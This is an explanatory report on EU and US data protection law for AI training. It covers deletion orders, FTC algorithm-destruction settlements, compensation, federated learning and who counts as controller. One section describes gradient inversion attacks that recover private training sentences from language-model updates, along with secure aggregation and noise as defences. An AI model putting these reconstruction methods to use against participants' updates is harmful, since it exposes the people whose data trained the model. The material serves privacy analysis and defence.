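No European authority appears to have ordered a company to delete a generative AI model. The Cross-Border Data Forum counted only one final GDPR decision about the launch of generative AI, the Italian one that the court annulled.

In cases about images, regulators have come closer to ordering the deletion of a model. According to Financier Worldwide's *GDPR enforcement*, the French and Greek authorities ordered Clearview AI to delete the biometric data it had collected illegally. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that Italy's regulator ordered the company behind ClothOff, a service that makes fake nude pictures, to limit its processing of Italian users' data immediately. A company can comply with such a limit without deleting its model.

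One reason for the lack of deletion orders is that Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest developers, tries to intervene before training. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes this supervision as voluntary and aimed at changing products before any processing starts. If this works, there is no unlawful model to delete, but it does nothing about models that companies have already trained.

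Regulators may also worry about losing in court. The Cross-Border Data Forum recounts that in March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million fine against Amazon. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. An order to destroy an expensive model would face at least as much scrutiny.

### American orders to destroy models

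The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law in the United States, has required companies to delete models since 2019. That year it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that had gathered information through a Facebook app, to delete algorithms as well as data, according to Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms*.

The best-documented case is Everalbum, a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had switched on face recognition for most users automatically and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, after promising to delete them. In a settlement, Everalbum agreed to delete those photos and the models it had developed with users' photos. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that Everalbum had 90 days to do so and confirmed the deletion in January 2022. The FTC used the same remedy in settlements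 with Edmodo, Rite Aid, and WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo.

A company that bought or received the data can also end up deleting it, along with models trained on it. OkCupid, a dating site, gave about three million users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014, in breach of its privacy policy. Although nobody had accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, it deleted the photos and the face recognition models it had trained on them after the FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

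The Everalbum settlement covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with the data, whether or not the model had memorised anyone's photo. Similar wording would also cover the start-up's table of average rates, which the start-up can keep using under the EDPB's approach.

These American cases are weaker evidence about large language models because they concern smaller companies or specialised products, and the companies mostly agreed to the terms. The FTC has also become more reluctant to burden AI companies. Krawiec's *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence* describes how the agency set aside an earlier order against the AI company Rytr in December 2025. Clarifai's deletion four months later suggests the remedy has survived, at least where a company broke a promise about people's data.

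### Compensation and collective actions

Marta can claim compensation under Article 82 if the breach caused her damage, including non-material damage such as distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the CJEU held that a breach alone is not enough, but that the damage does not have to meet a minimum level of seriousness.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this in November 2024 in a case about data that strangers had scraped from Facebook. It held that losing control of one's data can itself be damage and suggested that about €100 might be appropriate compensation. At that rate, two million freelancers could in theory claim €200 million from the start-up, ten times the €20 million maximum fine. But few people sue for €100, and each claimant would have to show that the start-up had copied her profile.

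The bank might have to pay too. Companies involved in the same unlawful processing can each be liable for the whole damage, and one that pays can recover a share from the others. The bank avoids liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. It could probably prove that for the scraping, but not if its own staff used the model to look up Marta's clients.

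Collective actions make small claims more practical. Article 80 lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to act for them. A 2020 EU directive also requires every member state to let approved organisations seek injunctions and redress for consumers, including over GDPR breaches. These organisations can act before training starts. Verbraucherzentrale NRW sent Meta a formal warning in 2024, before Meta postponed its training plan, but the association failed to get an injunction the following year.

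Damages are harder to win collectively. The Berlin court that dismissed the claim against X thought distress varied too much among users. The freelancers might do better if they each claimed the same small sum for loss of control.

### Can a developer launder data by anonymising the model?

The EDPB's treatment of anonymous models seems to let the start-up keep a product it made by breaking the law. The start-up could scrape the profiles unlawfully, build its table of averages, delete the profiles and sell the table to banks, which would face no consequences for the original breach.

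The EDPB says regulators can still punish the scraping and the training, and can also examine the anonymisation. When setting a fine, a regulator can take into account what the company gained from the breach. A fine near the €20 million maximum would remove a small start-up's profit and probably end the business, but for a very large company, a successful model might be worth more than the highest possible fine.

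It is less clear whether a regulator could order the start-up to delete the anonymous model. The EDPB refers to its general list of measures, which includes deleting a model, but the erasure power in Article 58 concerns personal data, and this model contains none. A regulator could try to rely on its power to bring processing into line with the GDPR. The start-up would reply that destroying a table of averages protects nobody, and a court might well agree.

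There is a good reason not to treat every unlawfully trained model as permanently unlawful. Marta is better off if the bank's model contains only average rates than if it can reproduce hers, and a developer that had to delete either kind would have less reason to build the safer one. But the EDPB's approach relies on fines and damages to deter unlawful training, and regulators have rarely imposed fines for it. An American-style deletion order would be a stronger deterrent because the developer would lose the product.

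In practice, this way out is open mainly to developers of small models, because most large language models would probably fail the anonymity test.

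## What does federated training keep private, and what does it leak?

Federated training lets a developer train a model without collecting the training data. Each participant keeps its data and sends back only changes to the model, but an attacker can sometimes work out the data from those changes. Attacks that recover text have become much stronger since 2024. The main defences are to combine many participants' changes before anyone sees them and to add noise.

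### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google with phones in mind. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. The server picks some of the participants and sends them the current model.
2. Each participant trains the model on its own data, often for several steps.
3. Each sends back its new weights, or the difference from the old ones.
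4. The server averages the results and uses the average as the model for the next round.

Participants with more data have more influence on the average:

w(t+1) = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k(t+1)

Here w_k(t+1) is the set of weights that participant k sends back, n_k is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total number of examples across all participants in the round.

Suppose three hospitals train a model to predict which heart patients will need to return to hospital. The table shows how one of the model's weights changes during a training round, starting from 0.50.

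| Hospital | Patients | Weight after local training | Share of all patients | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 300 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| C | 600 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| New model | 1,000 | | | 0.66 |

The server sends 0.66 to all three hospitals and the next round begins.

McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and usually contains much less. That is true, but an update can still include somebody's name. They acknowledged in a footnote that updates to some simple models reveal exactly which words a person has typed. This happens when a model has a separate row of weights for each word and training changes only the rows for words in the text.

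### Phones, hospitals and pooled computers

People use "federated" and "decentralised" for several arrangements, which differ a lot in what they keep private.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Who combines the updates | Where the data are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across phones | Up to millions of devices, a few thousand at a time | A company's server | On each phone |
| Across institutions | A few hospitals or banks | One of them, or a service provider | At each institution |
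| Peer-to-peer | Devices or institutions | Each participant, with its neighbours | With each participant |
| Pooled computers | Anyone lending computing power | Depends on the system | Often in a public dataset that every machine can copy |

People pool computers to train a large model without a data centre. *Agora* (2026) describes a run in which 330 contributors, most of them with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. They trained it on 500 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a model with 72 billion parameters, also trained over the internet, in a run that anyone could join.

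The usual privacy argument for federated learning does not apply to these projects, because they do not try to keep the text from participants. If a web page contains someone's phone number, copying the page to 330 machines only exposes the number to more people. Agora splits the weights so that no participant has the complete model, but this protects the model's commercial value and does not protect the people mentioned in the pages.

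### Why an update can reveal the data

A training program uses a gradient to adjust each of a model's weights and reduce its error. The program calculates the gradient from the training data, and in a very simple model anyone can work backward from the gradient to the data.

Suppose a hospital's model multiplies a patient's age and blood pressure by one weight each, then adds a constant. With the usual squared-error measure, the gradient for each weight is the prediction error times the patient's value, and the gradient for the constant is the error itself. For a patient aged 62 with a blood pressure of 150 and an error of 0.2, the hospital would send gradients of 12.4, 30 and 0.2. The recipient can divide the first two by the third to recover the patient's age and blood pressure.

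Averaging gradients over several patients makes it harder to recover their data. If a second patient is 40, with a blood pressure of 120 and an error of −0.1, the average gradients are 4.2, 9 and 0.05. Dividing the first two by the third now gives an age of 84 and a blood pressure of 180, which are wrong for both patients. But a large neural network has millions of gradients, which may contain enough information to separate the patients.

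Simple division does not work on most networks, so Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, searched for the data instead. They started with random data, calculated the gradient that these would produce, and adjusted the data to bring that gradient closer to the real one:

minimise ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

∇W is the gradient that the participant sent, and ∇W′ is the gradient of the invented data. When the two nearly matched, the invented images were almost identical to the real ones, and the invented sentences differed from the real ones by only a few words. This was the first demonstration of its kind, but it used untrained networks, some of them modified to make the attack possible, and small batches (a batch is the set of examples used to compute one gradient).

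*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) extended the attack to trained, much deeper networks and to high-resolution photographs. The attack could still recover several recognisable images from a gradient averaged over a batch of 100.

### Recovering text, 2024 to 2026

*DAGER* (2024) introduced an attack that reconstructs text from gradients. Text had seemed safer than images because an attacker can adjust a pixel gradually but cannot gradually turn one word into another. Because the model's vocabulary is limited, the attack can test every token in it to see whether that token could have contributed to the gradient. It then builds sentences one token at a time and drops any that stop fitting the gradient.

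With batches of 128 short texts, the attack scored between 98.2 and 99.7 out of 100 for word overlap on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. On the much smaller GPT-2, it scored between 0 and 30.3. The attack's test works only if the batch has fewer tokens than the model's internal width, which is 4,096 for this Llama model and 768 for GPT-2. A larger model can therefore leak more text in a single update.

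Long texts are harder to recover because they use up this limit quickly. In *SOMP*, Li and Li (2026) attacked GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, using film reviews of up to 512 tokens. The scores below measure how closely the recovered reviews matched the originals, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Reviews in the batch | DAGER | SOMP |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.4 | 89.3 |
| 8 | 39.2 | 73.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 76.4 |

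The highest recovery rate reported in a paper may not hold for other kinds of text. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) reports that its attack, GRAB, recovered up to 92.9% of the private training data. When Li and Li ran their own version of GRAB on batches of 16, it scored 24.3 on one set of short sentences and 0.9 on film reviews.

These attacks assume that the server can see one participant's update. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) showed that an ordinary participant can recover other people's sentences from the average alone. The attacker first subtracts its own update from the average. It then works out which words the others used, builds candidate sentences from them and checks which sentences fit the remaining gradient. Subtracting the gradients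 of the confirmed sentences makes the others easier to detect, so the attacker does this and searches again.

In one test, four other participants each trained on 32 short sentences. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly, and later passes found 49 more. In a smaller test, the attack recovered all 32 email passages when they were cut to 48 tokens or fewer. Recovery fell to about 40% with 512 short sentences and approached zero for much larger totals. The full attack works only on models with a particular internal design, such as Pythia and GPT-J, so these percentages may not hold for other models.

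Sharing fewer numbers is not a reliable defence either. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. DAGER still scored 94 to 95 on a fairly large LoRA update. Badiya, Manna and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion for images in *Breaking the Privacy Promise*, although in their attack the server also made participants train some extra weights that encode position.

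### Do the attacks work under realistic conditions?

Attacks that try to reconstruct training images from participants' updates often fail under realistic conditions. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed and tested these attacks and called them "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". Reconstruction was harder when participants trained for several steps before sending an update, because the server received only the total change. The attacks worked only early in training, and simple measures such as rounding the gradients could stop them.

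*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) found that reconstructing images from modern, well-optimised models was "improbable", even with one image per update. The study gave the attacker some advantages, such as knowing the correct labels, but it assumed that the server follows the rules and has no generative model trained on similar images to help it fill in missing details.

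Taking several local training steps is a much weaker defence for text than for images. Du and colleagues also thought the threat to language models was limited, but the DAGER attack, published a month later, scored 95.4 on GPT-2 even after participants had trained ten times on the same 16 texts.

A dishonest server can make the attack easier by altering the model before sending it out. *MineGrad* (2026) does this to make LoRA updates reveal a participant's data. *Hear No Evil* (2025) argues that such tampering is not a serious threat, because participants can check the weights for suspicious changes before training. Its detector targets attacks known in June 2025, fourteen months before *MineGrad* came out, so it may not catch that attack. Phone users would also find the check difficult, because they rely on the app to do it, and the app often comes from the company running the server.

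Uncertainty about these attacks has already affected a project in which two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmissions after heart failure. According to Valadi and colleagues, Sweden's data protection regulator concluded that the weights the providers shared might contain sensitive information that an attacker could expose, and the project did not continue. The project used tables of patient data, so the reassuring results for images would not have settled whether the weights were safe to share. The regulator has since become more favourable to federated learning where participants assess the risks properly.

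### Training without a server

In peer-to-peer training, no server receives everyone's updates, but each participant receives updates from its neighbours. Zhu and colleagues considered this worse than using a server, because any participant could steal its neighbours' data.

Participants can try to prevent this by revealing only sums. *Topology-Based Reconstruction Prevention for Decentralised Learning* (2023) tested this with private values that changed over time. Three colluding participants with 15 neighbours found at least one neighbour's value 11.0% of the time. They could do this by subtracting overlapping sums. If one sum covers hospitals A, B and C and another covers only B and C, the difference is A's value. The study also proved that exact reconstruction is impossible in certain network layouts, so a developer can reduce the risk by choosing who connects to whom.

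*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) showed that participants who follow the training protocol can sometimes reconstruct the data of others they aren't directly connected to, so trusting one's immediate neighbours isn't enough to keep data private.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a server add up the participants' updates without seeing any individual update. Participants agree on secret random numbers, called masks, which cancel out in the total.

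In the earlier example, hospitals A, B and C changed the weight by 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. Each hospital multiplies its change by its number of patients, which gives 40, 60 and 60. A and B agree on the mask 731, which A adds and B subtracts. B and C agree on the mask 258, which B adds and C subtracts.

| Hospital | Real value | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +731 | 771 |
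| B | 60 | −731 + 258 | −413 |
| C | 60 | −258 | −198 |
| Total | 160 | 0 | 160 |

The server divides 160 by the 1,000 patients and adds the result, 0.16, to the old weight of 0.50, which gives 0.66, as before. In a full system, every pair of participants shares a mask, so B could not expose A by telling the server one number. The system also uses new masks for every weight and adds with numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, which makes each masked value look random.

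Secure aggregation still reveals the total of the updates. In a federation of two hospitals, each can subtract its own update from that total to recover the other's, so secure aggregation would not have protected the two Swedish providers from each other. It also does not stop the attack by Shrikanth and colleagues, which requires only the average that every participant receives.

### Noise and trusted hardware

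Differential privacy can protect the total as well, by capping the size of each participant's update and adding noise. Shrikanth and colleagues found that capping alone made no difference to their attack, but with every level of noise they tried, the attack recovered no sentences exactly. They counted only perfectly recovered sentences in this test, so an attacker might still have recovered fragments.

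If each phone adds noise before sending its update, the server never sees an exact update. But the total noise grows with the square root of the number of phones when each adds its noise independently, so if 10,000 phones each add noise of size s, the total contains noise of about 100 times s. A server that adds the noise after aggregation needs to add only noise of size s, but users have to trust it with the exact total, and with the individual updates too if there is no secure aggregation. As a compromise, each phone can add a small share of the noise while secure aggregation hides everything except the noisy total.

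Adding enough noise to protect a single update can make a model much less accurate. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the noise needed to stop their attack reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to 45.3%. The same protection reduces accuracy far less when updates are averaged over thousands of participants, which favours companies with many users over a group of three hospitals.

Another option is trusted hardware, a protected part of the server's processor that runs the aggregation program. Participants can check which program is running before they send anything, and the server's owner should be unable to see their updates. Participants still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program, and the hardware does not stop the resulting model from revealing information about the training data. In *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023)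 expected trusted hardware to become more important for features that use generative AI.

### Google's keyboard

Google uses federated learning to train the small language models that suggest the next word and correct typing in Gboard, its phone keyboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty of these models. Each training round used updates from at least 6,500 devices. Each device capped the size of its update, and after aggregating the updates, the server added noise with a standard deviation seven times the cap. After taking part, a device had to wait between two and six days before taking part again.

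Seven models that rank possible words while someone types had ε values ranging from 5.13 for Russian to 9.56 for European Portuguese, with δ at one in ten billion. These guarantees are weak if judged by ε alone, but they cover everything one device contributes, whereas VaultGemma's smaller ε covers only about two pages of text.

People who speak a language with fewer users tend to get less protection, because the same devices have to take part in training more often. For the models that predict the next word, the researchers used a related measure, ρ, for which smaller values also mean stronger protection. Portugal had about 0.83 million devices and a ρ of 1.86, while Brazil had 16.6 million and a ρ of 0.45.

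Google had used secure aggregation for only two of these models, US English and European Spanish, because it made training notably slower. For the others, users had to trust Google not to examine their individual updates. Google also began training the models on public web pages before sending them to phones, and the privacy guarantee does not cover people mentioned in those pages.

Keeping data on phones also doesn't prevent the finished model from memorising that data. Secure aggregation and trusted hardware hide updates only during training. Even with added noise, the keyboard could learn to suggest a private phone number that thousands of people type.

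## Who is responsible under the GDPR when training is federated or decentralised?

A developer that sets up federated training is usually responsible for it under the GDPR, even if it never receives the raw data. The GDPR places duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data, and training a model on messages that never leave a person's phone is still processing.

Spain's data protection regulator (AEPD) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) write in *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025) that decentralisation "does not exempt" AI providers from data protection law. Training on each device still needs a legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and security. The paper is not an official EDPS policy position, but its conclusion follows from the GDPR's broad definition of processing.

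### Controllers that never see the data

The CJEU held in 2018 that a company can be a controller without having access to the data. Wirtschaftsakademie, a German education company, had a Facebook page. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' devices and gave the company only anonymous statistics. According to the court's press release, *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), the company was a joint controller because it could choose which audience the statistics covered, and so helped decide why and how Facebook processed visitors' data. EU Law Analysis (2018) quotes the court's finding that the law did not "require each of them to have access to the personal data concerned".

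That case (C-210/16) was about the directive that preceded the GDPR, but the court reached the same result under the GDPR in *Case C‑683/21* (2023). A Lithuanian health authority had commissioned a Covid app that collected data from 3,802 people, and had helped write its questions. The authority never handled the data, signed no contract and never acquired the app. The court held that the authority could still be a controller, unless it had expressly objected to the app's release beforehand. Organisations can also become joint controllers through separate decisions that complement each other, without any agreement between them, though they do not necessarily bear equal responsibility.

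The developer of a federated model usually has more influence than Wirtschaftsakademie had. It chooses the model, writes the program that runs on each device, decides which data the program reads and keeps the result.

Writing software does not by itself make someone a controller. The Advocate General in the Lithuanian case thought that a controller's influence "must relate to the processing of personal data itself", as Inside Privacy reported in *CJEU's Advocate General issues opinion on concept of controller, joint controller, processor*. A programmer who publishes free federated learning software and takes no part in the projects that use it is therefore probably not a controller.

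### When is a model update personal data?

The AEPD and EDPS want controllers to check case by case whether anyone could extract information about a person from the updates participants exchange. In 2025 they thought reconstructing the original data would not be possible in most cases. This is still broadly true of many image models, but recent attacks on language models have recovered whole sentences.

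Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues (2025), in *Technical insights and legal considerations for advancing federated learning in bioinformatics*, are more confident. They accept that earlier research identified an individual from a simple model using just 25 genes, but think such studies assume an unrealistic level of access for the attacker. They think techniques such as encryption and added noise can make these attacks "completely impractical". A hospital could use this to argue that its updates are anonymous, but only if it has installed and tested those defences.

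Under the relative test from *EDPS v SRB*, an update can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another. An organisation whose server receives each participant's update also has the model, so it has most of what an attacker needs to recover personal data from the updates. It has a much stronger case for anonymity if secure aggregation lets it see only the total of thousands of updates.

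An organisation that runs a server on someone else's behalf cannot treat the data as anonymous just because it cannot identify people itself, and the same is true of a company that hosts a model for its developer. Under the EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines, however, a research institute that receives coded hospital records and decides for itself how to use them can judge whether they are anonymous by whether it can identify the patients.

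A developer that receives only anonymous updates can still be a controller for the training that produced them. The Court of Justice held that Wirtschaftsakademie was a joint controller even though it also received only anonymous information.

### Three hospitals and a software firm

Suppose two public hospitals, A and B, and a private hospital, C, train a model to find slipped discs on scans. Each hospital trains on its own scans, and a software firm's server combines the model updates. Marta had a scan at hospital B before her back operation.

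Each hospital is the sole controller for the records it keeps to treat its patients. The hospitals are joint controllers for the training because they decided together what the model should do and which scans to use. The firm's role depends on what it does.

| What the firm does | Its likely role |
|---|---|
| Combines updates on the hospitals' instructions, for a fee | Processor |
| Helps decide what to train and keeps the model to sell | Joint controller |
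| Sells software that the hospitals run themselves, and receives no updates | Neither |

If the firm is a processor but uses the updates to improve its other products, it becomes a controller for that use.

#### What legal basis does each need?

The public hospitals can rely on their public task if it covers this kind of work. Hospital C will probably rely on legitimate interest, as will the firm if it is a joint controller. If the firm is a processor instead, it would not need its own legal basis for work it does on the hospitals' instructions.

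Scans are health data, so every controller also needs an exception under Article 9. The most likely exceptions are explicit consent and scientific research, but a research law written for hospitals and universities might not cover a firm developing a commercial product. The firm could avoid this problem by acting only as a processor and licensing the finished model from the hospitals. But it would then become a controller for its copy if the weights contained personal data.

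#### What must the agreement cover?

Article 26 requires joint controllers to divide their GDPR duties between them in a transparent arrangement and to make its essence available to patients. It specifically mentions informing people and handling their requests. The arrangement may also name a contact point. For this project, it should settle at least:

- which hospital tells patients about the training, and when;
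- who receives patients' requests and who answers them;
- who carries out the impact assessment and tests whether the updates leak data;
- how long anyone may keep an update;
- who reports a data breach to the regulator;
- who may release the model, and what happens to it if a hospital leaves.

The hospitals are jointly responsible even if they don't sign an arrangement, because the CJEU treats the arrangement as a duty of joint controllers, not a condition for being joint controllers.

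#### How does Marta's erasure request travel?

Suppose the firm is a joint controller and Marta writes to it because its name was on a leaflet.

1. The firm has no patients' names, so it asks which hospital treated her and forwards the request only to hospital B. If it sent her name to all three, hospitals A and C would learn that she had been a patient at B.
2. Hospital B checks whether she has a ground for erasure. The GDPR lets it refuse if erasure would seriously impair scientific research, but removing one scan out of thousands will rarely do that.
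3. Hospital B removes her scan from the training dataset. It may have to keep the original in her medical file, because national law often requires hospitals to keep medical records.
4. Hospital B tells the firm which training rounds used her scan, and the firm deletes any stored updates from those rounds that contain her data.
5. The controllers test whether the model itself has retained her data. If it has and retraining is proportionate, all three hospitals have to take part again.

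The fourth step requires good records. Malpetti and colleagues recommend software that tracks which data each experiment used, mainly so that others can audit and reproduce the results. The same records would help a hospital find the training rounds that used Marta's scan.

Retraining is harder to organise than with a central dataset. If hospital C has left the project, the others cannot rerun the training with its scans, so they may have to choose between a worse model and one that still contains Marta's data.

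### A phone maker and its keyboard

Suppose a phone maker uses federated learning to train a keyboard model on people's messages, much as Google does for Gboard.

The phone maker is the controller, since it decides what to train and how. Marta owns the phone, but the GDPR exempts personal activity such as writing to her friends. *Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning* (2020) describes the service provider as controller and processor combined. This is confusing, because a company that processes data for its own purposes is a controller. The paper also lists the phones' model parameters as the personal data but leaves out the original messages the phones train on.

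The phone maker's argument that it has no duties under the GDPR is strongest if Marta's phone adapts the model only for her and sends nothing back. The argument is very weak once updates from her phone improve the product for everyone.

#### The ePrivacy rule on access to a device

The phone maker must also comply with the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law behind cookie banners. Article 5(3) requires a company to get a person's informed consent before storing information on their device or accessing information already there, as the law firm Hunton explains in *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice and consent*. Consent is not required if the storage or access is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has explicitly requested.

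Sending the model to Marta's phone stores information on it. Having the phone read her messages and return an update very probably counts as gaining access to information. In EFDPO's *EDPB provides clarity on tracking techniques covered by the ePrivacy Directive*, the EDPB's chair lists local processing among the techniques discussed in the board's guidelines on this rule. The rule also covers non-personal data, so the phone maker cannot avoid it by anonymising the updates.

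Marta asked for a keyboard that suggests words, and storing a model on her phone may be strictly necessary for that. Training the next version for other customers is not necessary for that service, so the phone maker should ask for her consent. It cannot rely on legitimate interest instead, because Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive has no such exception. The directive also has no system of lead authorities, so a phone maker based in Dublin may face regulators in other countries.

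The Digital Omnibus would change these rules and the GDPR, and the EDPB and EDPS commented on both sets of changes in *Joint Opinion 2/2026*. The current rules apply until the EU adopts the Omnibus.

#### People who appear in the messages

Marta's consent does not cover her brother Joris. If she writes to a friend about Joris's new job, the phone maker needs another legal basis for using his data, probably legitimate interest. If she writes about his illness, the phone maker also needs an exception under Article 9, and neither explicit consent nor the exception for data he has made public will normally apply.

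The phone maker could reduce this problem by training only on common words and phrases, or by having the phone discard names and medical terms before training. Either method would still miss some sensitive messages, as filters do with scraped pages.

### Which duties become easier, and which harder?

| Duty | Hospitals | Keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Minimisation | Easier: the scans stay where they are | Easier: the messages stay on the phone |
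| Security | Easier: there is no central archive to steal, but three systems to protect | Mixed: there is no central archive, but the phones' owners are rarely security experts |
| Transfers abroad | Easier: only updates need to leave the EU | Easier, for the same reason |
| Checking data quality | Harder: nobody can compare the hospitals' scans directly | Harder: the maker cannot read the messages |
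| Detecting bias | Harder: each hospital sees only its own patients | Harder: the maker may not know who types what |
| Honouring rights | Harder if the model needs retraining | Easy to stop future training, but hard to trace past updates |

Federated training reduces how much data participants share, but not how much they use. A hospital that trains on ten years of scans when two would be enough breaks the GDPR's data minimisation rule, even if it shares none of them. Sending model updates outside the EEA is also a transfer under the GDPR if the updates are personal data.

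The AEPD and EDPS suggest that a server can check quality by asking participants for statistics about their data, and they consider similarity between datasets a sign of good quality, at least to some extent. This could be unfair to a hospital whose patients really are different. If hospital C treats many more elderly people than the others, a server that gives less weight to unusual data could make the model worse for those patients. Malpetti and colleagues point out that such differences can help a model work well for more people. The hospitals should therefore also test the finished model on each hospital's own patients.

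Privacy measures can make quality checks harder still. Looking for unusual updates is one defence against a participant that sends false data, but secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. The AEPD and EDPS recommend both kinds of measure without explaining how to combine them. A phone maker that uses secure aggregation could have each phone check its own data first, though an attacker who controls the phone can bypass the check.

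They also say that federation simplifies consent, because the data stay on the device. That is true of future training, which Marta can stop by changing a setting, but it does little for her past contributions. Once her phone's update has been averaged with others, the phone maker may be unable to tell which versions of the model it affected.

### Training with no central party

If the three hospitals exchanged updates directly instead of using a server, they would still be joint controllers. Their agreement would also need to cover what each hospital may do with the updates it receives from the others.

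Responsibility is much harder to assign in an open network. Suppose 400 volunteers lend their computers to train a language model on web pages, including pages from Marta's gardening forum. A few organisers wrote the software and chose the dataset, but they have not founded a company, and volunteers come and go.

The organisers are very likely controllers, because they decided what to train and which pages to train it on. They would struggle to rely on the exemption for personal activity if they plan to release the model to the public. The volunteers' position is less clear.

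#### What the blockchain guidelines suggest

The EDPB has not published guidelines on decentralised training, but its final *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) address a similar problem. A blockchain is a database that many computers, called nodes, copy and update together without a central operator.

The EDPB does not accept decentralisation as an excuse for ignoring the GDPR, and looks at what each participant decides. A blockchain node that only checks whether transactions meet technical rules might not be a controller. Nodes that choose which transactions to include, or agree to change the network's rules, may be controllers, alone or jointly.

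By analogy, a volunteer whose computer only carries out assigned calculations is probably not a controller. If the volunteers vote on which websites to add to the dataset, they look much more like joint controllers. A volunteer who downloads the weights and continues training alone is a controller for that training.

A volunteer who is not a controller may still be a processor, in which case the organisers would need a written contract with that volunteer. They could include it in the terms volunteers accept when they join. The EDPB warns that processors who do not comply with the rules on such contracts "would act as controllers". A strict application of this could make a student who lends a gaming computer responsible for millions of web pages. It would be more sensible for a regulator to pursue the organisers, but the student cannot be sure that it would do so.

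Where a network's node operators make the decisions themselves, the EDPB strongly encourages them to form a consortium or another legal entity, which would then be the controller. Marta could then write to that entity. But the guidelines cannot force anyone to found one, and people who joined a network to avoid having anyone in charge have little reason to do so.

The EDPB prefers networks that admit only approved participants, because responsibilities are then clearer. An organisation that chooses an open network should have good reasons, document them and consider whether it needs a blockchain at all. The EDPB also suggests in the guidelines that participants outside the EU could sign standard data transfer clauses before joining. A training project could adopt both ideas, but it would lose some of the openness that attracts volunteers.

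#### Erasure, and the limits of the analogy

The EDPB says that technical impossibility cannot justify breaking the GDPR. Controllers have to plan for erasure before they put personal data on a blockchain, and if they have not, they may have to delete the whole chain. The EDPB cites the AEPD's proof of concept as evidence that erasure is possible with suitable design and governance. A decentralised training project would similarly need a plan, before the first round, for removing a page from every copy of the dataset and for withdrawing a model that reveals someone's data.

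The EDPB's advice on roles in blockchains applies to training much better than its advice on storage does. A blockchain keeps a permanent history, and anyone can detect a change to it. Training replaces the old weights in every round, and participants can delete a web page from the dataset without breaking anything, but removing memorised data from the weights is difficult.

Even the guidelines' advice on roles applies to decentralised training only by analogy, and the CJEU has not ruled on who is responsible for such training. If a project uses a blockchain to record contributions or pay volunteers, the guidelines apply directly to any personal data in those records, but not to the training itself.

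#### Can whoever writes the rules be responsible?

A foundation might write the rules for a training network without running any of its computers. *Case C-604/22, IAB Europe* (2024) concerned an advertising association that set rules for how its members recorded people's privacy choices but had no direct access to the data they processed. The CJEU held that the association was a joint controller if it influenced the processing for its own purposes and so helped decide why and how it took place. Its rules were binding and covered in detail how members stored and shared the data. But the association was not automatically responsible for what others later did with people's choices, such as targeting advertisements.

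Rossi and Keller (2025), in *Are internet standard developing organisations data controllers under the GDPR?*, think that the specifics of the case mean it can hardly apply to every body that writes internet standards. This limit is sensible, because a group that publishes a file format for model updates has no say in whose data anyone trains on. But a foundation that chooses the dataset, excludes participants who break its rules and sells access to the finished model would find it very hard to deny that it is a controller.
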